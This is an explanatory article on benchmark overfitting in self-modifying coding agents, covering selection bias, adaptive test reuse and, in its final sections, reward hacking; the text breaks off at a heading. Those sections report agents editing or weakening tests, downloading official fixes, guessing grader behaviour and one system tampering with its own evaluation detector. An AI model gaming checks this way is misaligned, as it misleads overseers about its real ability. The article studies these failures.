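# Benchmark overfitting in self-modifying agents: development metrics, hidden promotion tests and adversarial evaluation

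## How a self-modifying agent is scored and selected

Benchmark overfitting, a long-standing problem in machine learning, occurs when a score on a fixed set of test tasks rises faster than the ability it is meant to measure. The problem also affects self-modifying agents, which are AI systems that edit their own code, prompts or tools and then run the edited version. Such an agent usually tells good edits from bad ones with an executable benchmark, a set of tasks that a program can mark without human help. It keeps the edits that raise its score, so the same tasks are used to guide the edits and to select among them, and researchers often publish the score on those tasks.

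Most of the examples are coding agents, which try to carry out programming tasks described in plain language. A coding agent is built around a large language model, which by itself only turns text into more text. To fix a bug, the model needs surrounding software, called the harness, that shows it the files, runs the commands it asks for and returns the output. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, count prompts, tools, memory, checking routines and control logic as parts of the harness. The harness can greatly affect performance. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that GPT-4 solved 2.7% of tasks on a smaller version of the SWE-bench coding benchmark with an early harness and 28.3% with a better one.

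*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) treats two ways of improving an agent as separate research programmes: retraining the model and editing the harness. Retraining changes the model's parameters, the numbers it learned from data. It is slow, but the gains tend to last and to spread across many tasks. Editing the harness leaves the parameters alone, and it is faster and easier to undo. The self-modifying agents that matter most for benchmark overfitting edit the harness around a frozen model, so any change in the score has to come from the new harness or from luck.

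Changing the agent is also different from changing the program it is working on. AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for finding better algorithms, rewrites candidate algorithms but not its own search loop, so *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) classifies what it does as task solving.

### One turn of the loop

Each turn begins with a parent, the version to build on. The simplest loops always use the incumbent, the current version that any new one would have to replace. Others keep an archive of old versions and choose parents from it. The Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a coding agent, picks parents with a probability that rises with their score and falls with the number of offspring they already have. It still picks a mediocre version occasionally, in case that version leads to a better one.

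The next step is diagnosis. The proposer, the part of the loop that suggests the next modification, reads logs of the commands the parent ran, the files it opened, the errors it met and usually the tasks it failed. In some systems the proposer is a separate agent that reads a summary of every earlier harness and its results, while in the Darwin Gödel Machine the parent reads its own logs. Either way, the proposer writes a short feature request, such as one for a tool that shows part of a long file instead of all of it.

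The agent then treats that request as an ordinary programming task, editing its own code. This is why so much of the work uses coding agents. If an agent uses the same skill to fix bugs in other people's software and to edit its own harness, getting better at the benchmark should also make it better at improving itself.

The edited version is called a candidate, and a program, the evaluator, runs it on the tasks and returns a score. Full runs are slow (one run of the Darwin Gödel Machine on SWE-bench took about two weeks), so a loop may try a candidate on a few tasks first and run more only if it looks promising. Scores are also noisy because language models have randomness built in. The same harness can solve a task on one run and fail it on the next.

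Last, the loop keeps the candidate or discards it. In the basic version, which Zhou and colleagues formalize, the candidate replaces the old agent if the loop accepts it; otherwise the old agent stays. The Darwin Gödel Machine is more lenient and archives any candidate that compiles and can still edit code. Scores still affect selection later, when the loop chooses parents and when the researchers choose which version to present.

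### What an executable test checks

A software test is a small program that runs a piece of code and compares the result with an expected one. SWE-bench uses two kinds. Some tests fail on the original code and pass once the problem is fixed, which shows that the fix works. Others pass both before and after, which shows that the fix broke nothing nearby. A candidate solves a task only if both kinds pass. Running the tests takes little compute, and the results are repeatable and hard to dispute. A failed test also produces an error message that helps the proposer find the cause.

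But a test covers only the behaviour that somebody thought to test. A patch can pass and still be too sprawling for the next programmer to follow, or open a security hole in code that no test exercises. Zhou and colleagues make the same point about quality and security. Cognition, a company that makes coding agents, has tried to grade some of what tests miss with FrontierCode 2.0. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (October 2026), it has 132 tasks from open-source projects and grades whether each project's maintainers would accept the change. This includes whether the change stays within its scope, matches the style of the surrounding code and risks breaking something later.

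Tests mostly miss the things users want but never mention, and they can also require things the task never mentions. In one SWE-bench task, the reported bug is that a function in the scikit-learn library ignores its "copy" setting. The hidden test requires the repaired function to issue a deprecation warning with one exact wording, which the original developers settled on in a discussion that the agent can't see. OpenAI judged the task nearly impossible to solve honestly. An edit that helps a self-modifying agent guess what such tests require will raise its score but do little for anyone with a bug to fix.

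### Three benchmarks

Three benchmarks come up again and again in this literature.

Each task in SWE-bench Verified is a real problem report from one of 12 open-source Python projects. The agent gets the report and the code as it stood before the fix, and its edit counts only if it passes hidden tests of the two kinds above. The original *SWE-bench* (2023) has 2,294 tasks. For the Verified version, OpenAI had 93 developers screen 1,699 of them for unfair tests and vague descriptions, and kept 500.

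Polyglot is a benchmark of 225 short programming exercises in C++, Go, Java, JavaScript, Python and Rust, all from the teaching site Exercism. The open-source coding assistant project aider (2024) chose them by testing seven models on 697 exercises and keeping those that three or fewer models solved. Unit tests grade the solutions, and on the public leaderboard a model that fails its first attempt sees the test results and gets a second attempt, according to Epoch AI's *Aider Polyglot*.

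Terminal-Bench consists of command-line tasks, such as compiling a program, training a model or configuring a system. According to *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026), each task consists mainly of a written instruction, an isolated software environment, a test suite and a reference solution. Versions 2.0 and 2.1 each have 89 tasks, and version 4.0, from August 2026, has 66.

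All three are fixed lists of tasks, which become less reliable measures over time. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and gave two reasons in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). First, engineers reviewed 138 of the 500 tasks, chosen because OpenAI's o3 model did not reliably solve them, and found serious faults in 59.4% of those 138. The second reason was contamination, meaning that tasks or solutions were already in the models' training data. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce details of some tasks or their official fixes from memory. If an agent's underlying model is contaminated, this affects every score the agent gets, including its starting score.

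Terminal-Bench changes its tasks in public. Terminal-Bench (2026) repaired 28 of the 89 tasks for version 2.1, including one whose instructions and tests required different database languages. Version 3.0 introduced 74 new, harder tasks. Anthropic's Fable 5, running in the Claude Code harness, scored 83.8% on version 2.1 and 33.8% on version 3.0 in Terminal-Bench's own comparison from the summer of 2026, so a Terminal-Bench score means very little without a version number.

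Faulty tasks may matter less than feared to a loop that only needs to know which of two versions is better. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Linderman and Re) compared 19 agents before and after the version 2.1 repairs. Scores rose by up to 12 percentage points, but the ranking of the agents barely changed (a rank correlation of 0.958, where 1 means an identical order). This is less reassuring for a self-modifying agent, which may have spent fifty turns reading logs from the faulty tasks and adapting to the faults.

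### From proof to benchmark score

The idea of a program that rewrites itself is much older than language models, and one influential version did not involve benchmarks at all. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a machine that may change any part of its own code, but only once it has proved that the change is worth making. The machine starts with an ordinary problem-solving program and a proof searcher. It also holds a set of axioms, the starting assumptions for its proofs, which describe its hardware, its own code, what it knows of its environment and a utility function. Typically the utility is the total reward that the machine can expect over the rest of its life:

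utility = E[ r(now) + r(now + 1) + … + r(T) ]

Here r(t) is the reward at step t, T is the end of the machine's life, and E is the average over the ways the environment might behave. The proof searcher works through possible rewrites and proofs until it proves that making a particular rewrite now gives higher utility than leaving the code as it is. The machine then makes that rewrite, which may replace the proof searcher too.

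"Leaving the code as it is" includes continuing the search and perhaps finding a better rewrite later. A rewrite that passes the test therefore beats waiting as well, so Schmidhuber can show that the machine doesn't get stuck on a change that is merely better than the current code. He also states the guarantee's limits. The machine has to pass over any improvement that it can't prove, whether because its axioms are too weak or because it runs out of time or memory. And if the axioms describe the environment wrongly, the rewrite may be a mistake even though the theorem is valid.

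Requiring proof that a change helps would block almost every change to an agent that runs on a language model. Zhang and colleagues give the example of adding a tool for running tests. Whether the tool helps depends on how the model was trained and what else is in the harness, and it may just confuse the model, so nobody can prove the benefit in advance. The Darwin Gödel Machine instead makes the change and scores the modified agent on a benchmark. Replacing proof with testing is clearly the right choice if the agent is to make any progress.

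When a benchmark score replaces a proof, the case for each change rests entirely on the benchmark. The Gödel machine's proof covered its entire future, as far as the axioms described it, while a score covers a few dozen or a few hundred tasks. A high score is also weaker evidence when it is the best of many tries, whereas a proof is equally valid however many attempts failed before it. Zhang and colleagues state as a key assumption that a higher benchmark score indicates better coding ability, and hence a better ability to self-modify. If that assumption fails, nothing else in the loop would catch the error.

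### Scores, population performance and the three roles of a task

A score is a fact about particular tasks and particular runs. Suppose a harness h attempts n tasks, m times each. Then

score(h) = successful runs ÷ (n × m)

What anyone building an agent wants to know is something else:

population performance(h) = the probability that h solves a new task from the distribution that the benchmark samples

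Wang and colleagues seek the harness with the highest expected success on the task distribution, but their procedure returns the one with the highest average success on a batch of tasks. When a single harness runs once on tasks that were not used to build it, its score is an unbiased but noisy estimate of its expected success on the distribution. The score is no longer an unbiased estimate once the loop has used it to choose among harnesses.

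SWE-bench Verified, Polyglot and Terminal-Bench are not random samples of the work a company would give an agent. SWE-bench Verified samples resolved problem reports from 12 Python projects, excluding those that reviewers rejected. Polyglot samples exercises that models in 2024 often failed, and Terminal-Bench contains tasks its contributors thought worth writing. Fresh tasks from the same source as a benchmark can show whether a score overstates an agent's performance on tasks from that source, but they can't show whether an agent that performs well on them is useful at work.

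In principle, a self-modifying agent is evaluated on three separate sets of tasks. The proposer may see and learn from the results and logs of the development tasks. It never sees the promotion test, which decides whether a candidate replaces the incumbent. Researchers use the final held-out tasks only to report the result, not to make any decision inside the loop. But Wang and colleagues complain that earlier work on evolving harnesses searched with the unit tests of the same benchmarks on which it then reported success. By contrast, *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) splits the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0 into 36 for development and 53 held out, with a similar mix of difficulty in each, and lets its agents iterate only on the 36.

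An invented example shows the problem with using one task set to guide changes, select candidates and report results. An agent starts out solving 20 of 50 repair tasks, or 40%. The logs show that long test outputs are crowding the problem report out of the model's context, so the proposer changes the harness to show only the last 200 lines of output. The new candidate solves 24 tasks, and the loop promotes it. The logs then show three failures in one project whose tests need an unusual command. The proposer adds the command to the prompt, and the loop promotes the next candidate, which solves 27. Finally, the proposer rewords the planning instructions. The rewording has no effect, but two more tasks succeed by chance, and the loop promotes the third candidate with 29. The researchers report a rise from 40% to 58%, which includes the two tasks gained by chance.

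Suppose the first and last versions solve 40% and 46% of thousands of new tasks from the same source. The reported gain is 18 points, but the real gain is 6. Shorter outputs account for all 6, because long outputs are common across tasks. That change gained 8 points on the 50 tasks, of which 2 points, or one task, were luck. The unusual command rarely helps outside that one project. No step involved cheating, and each looked sensible when the loop took it. But the loop used the same 50 tasks to find the changes, approve them and measure the result, so it can't tell which of the three promotions was a real improvement.

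## How repeated selection inflates a benchmark score

The 12 points between the invented agent's reported gain and its real one are its optimism gap, the improvement measured on the reused tasks minus the improvement in population performance. Some of that gap came from false promotions, which are accepted changes that don't improve population performance. Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, trace false promotions to three sources:

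- Within a round, the loop picks the luckiest of several candidates.
- Over many rounds, it runs so many tests that a useless change eventually passes one.
- Later candidates take their shape from earlier results on the same tasks, which is called adaptive dependence.

Statisticians have long had corrections for lucky picks and repeated testing, which would cause errors even if every round used new tasks. Adaptive dependence arises only when a loop reuses its tasks, and the standard corrections don't cover it.

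### Picking the luckiest candidate

Suppose 80 agents are equally good, and each would solve 40% of tasks in the long run. Each attempts 50 tasks, and their errors are independent, so one agent's failure on a task says nothing about whether another will fail. The standard error, the typical distance between a score and the true rate, is

standard error = √(0.4 × 0.6 ÷ 50) ≈ 6.9 points

About two thirds of the agents will score between 33% and 47%. The highest of 80 draws from a bell curve is on average about 2.43 standard errors above the mean, so the best agent should score about 40 + 2.43 × 6.9, or 57%. Publishing that score next to a 40% baseline would show a 17-point gain even though no agent is better than the baseline, an effect statisticians call the winner's curse.

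| Tasks per agent | Standard error | Expected score of the best of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6.9 points | 57% |
| 200 | 3.5 points | 48% |
| 2,000 | 1.1 points | 43% |

Adding tasks reduces the inflation slowly, since halving it takes four times as many. Trying fewer candidates reduces it less than one might expect. With only 10 agents on 50 tasks, the highest score should still be about 51%.

Testing the winner on fresh tasks gives an unbiased score. If it attempts another 50 tasks, its expected score is 40%, because it wasn't selected for its luck on those. Alternatively, evaluators can keep the original tasks and require a higher score. The Bonferroni correction divides the acceptable risk of error, say 5%, by the number of candidates. With 80 candidates and 50 tasks, an agent then has to solve 32 tasks (64%) to count as better than 40%. This limits false positives, but an agent that really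 solves half of all tasks would reach that threshold only about 3% of the time.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, looked for the winner's curse in real prompt tuning. They tested eleven open-weight models, including Qwen3 and Llama 3.1, and two automatic tuners on maths and law questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. Each tuner produced a shortlist of prompts, which the researchers scored on a separate pool of questions. The best prompt's score on that pool exceeded their reference value by 1.0 to 3.1 points on average, depending on the subject and the tuner. This was enough to change decisions about whether tuning beat the default prompt. For maths questions and a random-search tuner, judging by the best prompt's score gave the right answer in only 21 of 44 cases. The researchers' own method, which repeatedly chooses on one half of the pool and scores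 on the other, was right in 42.

The gap of 1.0 to 3.1 points probably overstates the winner's curse. The reference value is for a rule that picks among the shortlisted prompts with nearly equal probability, so part of the gap is the best prompt's real advantage over the others. The researchers acknowledge that the gap mixes estimation error with a difference between reporting rules.

### Shared tasks and similar agents

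Independent errors are a pessimistic assumption for a self-modifying agent. A candidate is usually its parent plus one edit, and both attempt the same tasks, so they tend to succeed and fail together. The sensible comparison is therefore task by task. For task i, the paired difference is

Z(i) = candidate's result on task i − incumbent's result on task i

where a success counts 1 and a failure 0. Tasks that both solve or both fail contribute nothing, and the average of the differences is the measured gain. When the real gain is small, the standard error of that average is about √(d ÷ n), where d is the share of tasks on which the two agents disagree. Two independent agents with a 40% success rate disagree on 48% of tasks, so on 50 tasks the standard error of the gain is 9.8 points. If they disagree on 12%, or 6 tasks, it falls to 4.9.

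The same halving applies to the 80 agents. If any two of them disagreed on only 6 of the 50 tasks, the best should score about 48% rather than 57%. An unusually easy batch of tasks would still raise every score, including the baseline, so its effect would cancel out in the comparison.

Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, found this kind of similarity among 66 classifiers for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of images, compared with the 62% expected from their accuracies if their errors were independent. Under the standard theory, if nobody adapts the models to the results, one can test 257,397 models on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images with a 95% probability that every score is within one percentage point of the model's true accuracy. Accounting for similarity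 increases that number about fourfold.

Agents built on language models get less of this benefit than image classifiers do. An image classifier normally gives the same answer every time, but an agent's results vary between runs, so even a candidate with a meaningless edit can score higher by chance. This is how the reworded instructions in the invented example gained two tasks. Running each version several times averages out this luck, but it doesn't correct for benchmark tasks that happen to suit one version.

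### Testing round after round

Suppose a loop proposes one candidate per round and tests it on new tasks, with a 5% chance of promoting a useless candidate. If every candidate is useless, the chance of at least one false promotion is 64% after 20 rounds (1 − 0.95^20) and 98% after 80. Using new tasks doesn't prevent false promotions, but it exposes them afterwards, because the promoted agent will score no better on the next batch. To keep the overall chance of a false promotion at 5%, the loop has to spread that 5% over all its rounds and require stronger evidence in each.

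Many loops have no such test and promote whatever scores highest. A useless edit then has slightly less than an even chance of promotion each time, because of ties.

### Why reusing the tasks is different

Dividing the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests works only if each candidate is independent of the tasks used to evaluate it. In a self-modifying agent, only the first candidate meets this condition. The agent bases the second on the first one's results, and by the fiftieth, the harness may contain dozens of traces of the same 50 tasks.

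Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, demonstrated the effect on data with nothing to learn. They generated 20,000 examples with 10,000 random attributes each, labeled every example by coin flip, and split the examples evenly into a training set and a holdout set, which is data kept aside for checking. A simulated analyst measured how each attribute correlated with the label in both sets and discarded any whose correlations were weak or had opposite signs. From the remaining attributes, the analyst took the 500 with the strongest training correlations and built a classifier that predicted each label by their majority vote. It scored over 63% on the holdout set, though no classifier can be expected to predict coin flips better than 50% of the time.

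Each attribute's correlation arose by chance in those particular examples and was worth very little alone, but 500 such correlations, all favouring the right answers on the same examples, add up. A correction for the number of tests would not have caught the problem. The analyst checked 10,000 attributes against the holdout set, and a Bonferroni correction for that many tests gives a threshold of about 52%. The worthless classifier scored 11 points above that.

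A harness can accumulate changes that helped on these tasks only by chance in much the same way. Each small change stays in, and the proposer designs the next one to work with it. The proposer may also have the logs, which are far more informative than a correlation.

### How fast a test set wears out

Adaptive data analysis studies how many questions, such as a candidate's error rate, an analyst can ask of one sample before the answers no longer hold for the population. If the analyst fixes k questions in advance and has n examples, the largest error in the answers grows roughly as √(log k ÷ n). If the analyst chooses each question after seeing the earlier answers, it can grow as fast as √(k ÷ n), as Mania and colleagues explain. For 80 candidates and 500 tasks, ignoring constants, these errors are about 9 and 40 percentage points.

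A test set becomes less reliable with reuse because every exact answer reveals a little about which examples are in it. *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard* (Hardt and Ullman, 2014) describes an attack that exploits this. In each round, an analyst asks about n² questions, where n is the number of examples in the hidden sample. The questions are based on fingerprinting codes, a technique used to watermark digital content, and the answers identify one example in the sample. The analyst leaves that example out of the next round's questions and identifies another. After almost n rounds, only a handful of examples remain unknown, and the analyst can easily find a question for which the sample gives a badly wrong answer.

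The attack works against any efficient way of answering, not just against exact scores. Hardt and Ullman conclude that, under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient method can stay accurate for more than about n³ adaptive questions. *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery* (2014) tightened this limit to about n², which is nearly optimal. For questions fixed in advance, the limit is exponential in n.

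With the best possible way of reporting scores, the n² limit for a benchmark of 500 tasks is 250,000 candidates, far more than any current self-modifying agent tries. Returning the exact score, as most loops do, can fail after a number of candidates roughly proportional to n. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2014) showed in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* that adding a carefully chosen amount of random noise to each score closes most of this gap, because the noise hides the influence of any single example.

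Another defence is to give the proposer fewer or shorter answers. If all the feedback it has received fits into b bits, it could have seen at most 2^b histories, and each history leads to candidates that someone could in principle have listed beforehand. Adaptive dependence then becomes an ordinary multiple-testing problem. Twenty rounds of yes-or-no feedback allow about a million histories, and correcting for a million tests is feasible because the sample size needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of tests. Full logs run to millions of bits, so the same correction would be impractical. REUSE, the promotion procedure that Sun and colleagues propose, relies on this kind of counting.

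### Why old benchmarks held up

If the worst case were typical, the most popular machine learning benchmarks should have become useless years ago. By 2019 researchers had been tuning image classifiers on ImageNet and the smaller CIFAR-10 for almost a decade. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for both by repeating the original collection procedures as closely as they could, then ran a decade's worth of models on them. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet.

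The drop in accuracy on the new test sets does not follow the pattern expected from overfitting. Later models had more opportunity to adapt to the old test images, so they should have lost the most, but they generally lost less. Each point gained on the old test sets went with a gain of 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 set and 1.1 on the new ImageNet set, and the ranking of models hardly changed. Recht and colleagues attribute the drop to slightly harder images. When they kept only the easiest images from their new pool, they recovered almost the original ImageNet accuracies.

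A lower score on a new test set can reflect overfitting or a harder test, and the two are difficult to separate fully. Kaggle, which hosts machine-learning competitions, offers a cleaner comparison. It splits each test set in two and shows contestants their score on the public part throughout, but reveals their score on the private part only at the end. In 2014 Dwork and colleagues cited Kaggle as clear evidence that reusing a test set leads to overfitting. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) checked 120 competitions, some with tens of thousands of submissions, and found little sign of it. Even among the best submissions, the effect was typically under one percentage point of accuracy.

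Ordinary tuning shows a similar pattern. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) reports that about 60% of runs that tuned a model's settings did not overfit to the validation data. The rest usually overfit only mildly, though a few ended with settings worse than the defaults.

These results are substantial evidence against the assumption that reusing a benchmark ruins it, but they are less reassuring about coding agents. The Kaggle competitions with large gaps mostly had very small test sets or a faulty split. One had a public set of 90 examples, and another had about 4,000 recordings from only seven people. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks from 12 projects, which makes it more like the seven-person dataset than like ImageNet. Kaggle contestants also saw only a score, while a proposer often sees everything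 the agent did.

### Agents that do machine-learning research

One explanation for the durability of benchmarks is that successful strategies can be described briefly. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) proposed measuring overfitting by the length of the description an expert would need to rebuild the model, assuming the expert knew the field but had learned nothing from the test set. A short description can hold little information about the chance features of the test set.

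Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, tested this with Claude Opus agents running in Claude Code. An "explorer" agent repeatedly edited training code, trained a model and received the model's score on a validation set, for up to several hundred rounds. Whenever the explorer achieved a new best score, a second agent compressed the strategy into 32 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). A third agent, the "reproducer", then tried to match the result from those 32 tokens and the training data, without access to the validation set or the explorer's code.

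Across eight datasets, including census records, images and language modelling, the reproducer matched the explorer to within 5% or beat it on 38 of 41 checkpoints. The explorers' scores on validation data also stayed close to their scores on untouched data. With an empty prompt, the reproducer only matched the explorer's first attempt, so the 32 tokens carried useful information.

The researchers also replaced the explorer's score with one bit saying whether the new model beat the best so far. The explorer did as well as it had with scores, or slightly better, on all eight datasets. Because this feedback is so sparse, a counting argument can also guarantee how accurate the accepted models' scores are. With 50 attempts, at most seven improvements and 5,000 validation examples, the first accepted model's score is within 2.4 points of its true value and the seventh's within 4.7, with 95% confidence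 overall. These margins shrink with the square root of the number of examples, so for a benchmark of 50 tasks they would be about 24 and 47 points, which is still valid but too wide to be of practical use.

To check that their method could detect overfitting, Bertran and colleagues tried to cause it. They gave explorers the validation examples and told them to maximize the validation score by any means. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than on untouched data, often because the agent had trained on the validation examples. Reproducers working from 128-token prompts failed to match the explorer at each of these 38 checkpoints, but at only 6 of the other 64.

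This is the best evidence so far that AI agents don't overfit much when they search normally. The conditions were more favorable than those most self-modifying agents face, with at least 5,000 validation examples and only a score or a single bit as feedback. The researchers also note that an agent whose model memorized validation data during training could get around both restrictions, and their experiments can't fully rule this out.

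A short description also protects less against overfitting on a small benchmark. The unusual test command in the invented example fits into a dozen tokens, yet it won 3 of the 50 tasks and would help almost nowhere else. A reproducer given those tokens and run on the same 50 tasks would win the same 3, so the result would reproduce.

### When the agent can widen its own options

Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, study how a self-modifying agent can enlarge the set of predictors it could become, a problem that a Kaggle contestant with a fixed type of model doesn't have. They consider every predictor that the agent could reach through its own edits and measure the capacity of that family by its VC dimension, the largest number of examples that the family can label in every possible way. If a family can fit any answers to 50 examples, a perfect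 score on those 50 is no evidence of ability.

Their main theorem is that learning from a finite sample comes with a guarantee for any population if and only if the capacity of the reachable family has a fixed limit. They illustrate it with a learner that classifies points using a polynomial and may raise the polynomial's degree whenever this improves its own objective. No increase makes the fit to the data worse, but without a cap on the degree, the capacity grows forever and the guarantee disappears.

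They propose a rule with two gates. A change passes only if

- the error on validation data falls by at least 2ε + τ, where ε is the largest sampling error to expect across the permitted family and τ is the smallest improvement worth having; and
- the new version stays inside a family whose capacity is at most K, fixed before anyone looks at the validation data.

With high probability, every accepted change is then a real improvement of at least τ, and the loop can reuse the same validation set for any number of changes. However, ε grows roughly as √(K ÷ n), so the permitted family has to be small compared with the number of examples.

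For a harness around a language model, this condition is very hard to meet. A harness of L bits can take at most 2^L forms, which caps its capacity at L. A prompt of 1,000 characters is about 8,000 bits, compared with 50 or 500 tasks. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee for the loops that people run today, but it doesn't imply that they overfit. Large neural networks also generalize far better than worst-case bounds predict, and the explorers of Bertran and colleagues used a tiny part of the freedom they had. Wang, Dorchen and Jin leave how to design a usable capacity measure as an open problem. They add that the guarantee holds only while the gates stay fixed, because an agent that can edit its own acceptance rule may gain more by weakening the rule than by improving.

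## How a candidate can pass the tests without doing the task

The hypothetical agent in the earlier example overfitted, but it did fix the bugs that raised its score. A candidate can also score higher without getting any better at the task. It may exploit a gap between what the tests check and what the task requires, which is called reward hacking. It may also benefit from contamination, where the model saw the answers in training or the candidate can look them up during the test.

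### Telling the causes apart

A self-modification loop measures only whether the score went up. To find out why it rose, evaluators can change the tasks, change the marking or read the logs of what the agent did.

Testing on new tasks from the same source can reveal that a gain came from fitting chance features of the old tasks, but it doesn't reliably reveal reward hacking. If a candidate has started switching off failing tests, it can do the same on new tasks, and the whole gain carries over. To catch this, evaluators need to mark the same solutions more strictly, with extra hidden tests or a reviewer who reads the code. Stricter marking doesn't detect chance fits, because those solutions do solve the tasks.

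Stricter tests and other tasks from the same projects can both fail to detect contamination. A remembered fix is usually correct, so it passes stricter tests, and the other tasks may be in the training data too. A better check is to use tasks written after the model's training data ends and give the model no internet access. Evaluators can also check whether the model can reproduce the official fix from memory, as OpenAI did.

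Contamination raises both the parent's and the candidate's scores, which cancels much of its effect when the loop compares them. The effect no longer cancels if an edit helps the model use what it remembers, for example by prompting it to recall how the project's maintainers fixed the bug.

Contamination also makes faulty tests easier to pass. OpenAI found evidence that models were more likely to solve SWE-bench Verified problems they had seen in training, because they knew details that the tests required but the problem description left out. In the scikit-learn task, for example, a model that remembered the exact warning could pass.

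### What coding agents do

*The Verification Horizon* (2026), by the team that develops the Qwen models, gives the most detailed list of exploits. The team ran a version of Qwen-Turbo on repair tasks built from code changes on GitHub, and an automated reviewer checked the record of each attempt for seven kinds of suspicious behaviour. The model solved 60.0% of the tasks.

| Behaviour | Example | Share of attempts | Solved when present |
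|---|---|---|---|
| Overfitting to visible tests | Code that branches on a test's sample inputs | 30.0% | 51.6% |
| Mining the project's history | Searching saved versions of the code for the fix | 21.1% | 56.6% |
| Patching with the grader in mind | Keeping a change because of a guess about hidden tests | 8.8% | 56.4% |
| Tampering with the test environment | Changing which tests run, or their time limits | 8.3% | 41.5% |
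| Looking up the fix | Searching online for the exact title of the bug report | 7.0% | 61.7% |
| Retrieving the solution | Downloading the official patch | 4.3% | 72.3% |
| Tampering with expected answers | Weakening a check or editing a stored correct output | 3.7% | 47.3% |

In one case of retrieval, the agent recognized the title of a code change to Cloudflare's Terraform plugin, worked out its number and requested the finished patch from GitHub. Retrieval counts as contamination because the answer is available to the agent, and as reward hacking because the agent fetches that answer instead of solving the task.

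A subtler method is to guess how the grader will behave. One agent debated whether to restore a test file it had changed, and its reasoning depended on whether the grader would replace the file anyway. Other systems have targeted the scoring program itself. The Darwin Gödel Machine once tampered with a detector used in its own evaluation, and AlphaEvolve has found loopholes in its evaluators.

The percentages cover suspicious behaviour, some of which is harmless. The team's example of tampering with expected answers is an agent that created a new test file in the project's test folder, which is much less serious than changing the existing answers.

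Of the shortcuts, only retrieval was associated with a much higher success rate. The Qwen team had already deleted later versions of the code from each project's history and cut off internet access for tasks that didn't need it, which they say made the other shortcuts less rewarding. Another possible explanation is that agents try shortcuts mainly when they are stuck on a hard task, so attempts with shortcuts would fail more often even if each shortcut helped.

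In a second experiment, the team trained two versions of Qwen-Turbo with reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. Both were rewarded for passing tests, but one was also trained with a monitor that penalized shortcuts. Across three variants of SWE-bench, the version trained without the monitor passed 68.8% of attempts on average, but 28.6% of all attempts passed using a flagged shortcut. The version trained with the monitor passed 61.1%, and 0.6% of attempts were flagged passes. A loop that compared only pass rates would have kept the version trained without the monitor, although its rate of unflagged passes was 20 points lower. Some of the flagged solutions may have been correct, so the 20-point gap probably overstates the difference in ability.

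### Faulty tests invite exploitation

Reward hacking is much more common when the tests are wrong. Gomez (2026), in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, gave eight models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, nine hard programming problems whose tests rejected valid answers or contained errors. In 23.6% of 360 attempts, the models hard-coded an answer or edited the test files. On nine problems with sound tests, the rate was close to zero. The 23.6% overstates the rate for models in general, because Gomez had excluded six other models that rarely hacked in an initial screening.

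This is a problem for self-modifying agents, because their proposers usually work from the tasks that the parent failed. In the Qwen team's data, the tasks that their model never solved were far more often unclear or badly tested than the tasks it usually solved. A proposer that keeps studying the same failures is therefore more likely to be working on tasks where an exploit can raise the score but an honest improvement can't.

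### Attempts that could change the score

Some exploits can't change the score. In *FrogNano*, Kim, Shi and colleagues (2026) examined attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks by a small coding model they had trained. They used a rubric to judge whether each suspicious behaviour was *present*, meaning that the agent did it, and whether it was *effective*, meaning that it could plausibly have changed the score.

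In this setup, the grader replaces certain test files with its own hidden versions before it runs anything. If the agent deletes a check from one of those files, the exploit is present but has no effect. If it deletes a check from any other test file, the deletion remains during grading and can hide something the patch broke.

The rubric also separates hacking from ordinary work that resembles it:

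- Reading old versions of the code is normal debugging. Reading versions saved after the starting point of the task can reveal the official fix.
- Updating a test to match the behaviour that a correct fix produces is normal. Weakening it so that it accepts wrong behaviour is a hack.
- A patch that misunderstands the bug is just a bad patch. It becomes a hack if it steers the reported example around the faulty code, such as by switching to another method for matrices of five or more rows because the reported failure starts at five.

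Simple search rules flagged 546 of 2,499 attempts as possible hacks, and language-model judges confirmed 31 of these. Most of the rest were false alarms. Searching logs for suspicious commands is therefore likely to overstate the number of hacks, perhaps many times over.

The paper's totals are inconsistent, however. The 31 confirmed cases are 1.2% of all attempts, but elsewhere Kim and colleagues put the rate of attempted hacks at 2.5% and at 3.07%. They also report that no hack was effective, yet their worked example is a "confirmed effective" hack, in which the agent downloaded the official fix for a bug in the web framework Django, submitted almost identical code and passed. The two-part test is useful, but the claim that no hack was effective is doubtful.

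Failed attempts to pass the tests without doing the task can't cause a false promotion. They are still worth recording in a self-modifying agent, because a later edit to the harness might remove whatever blocked them.

### Failing hidden tests does not prove hacking

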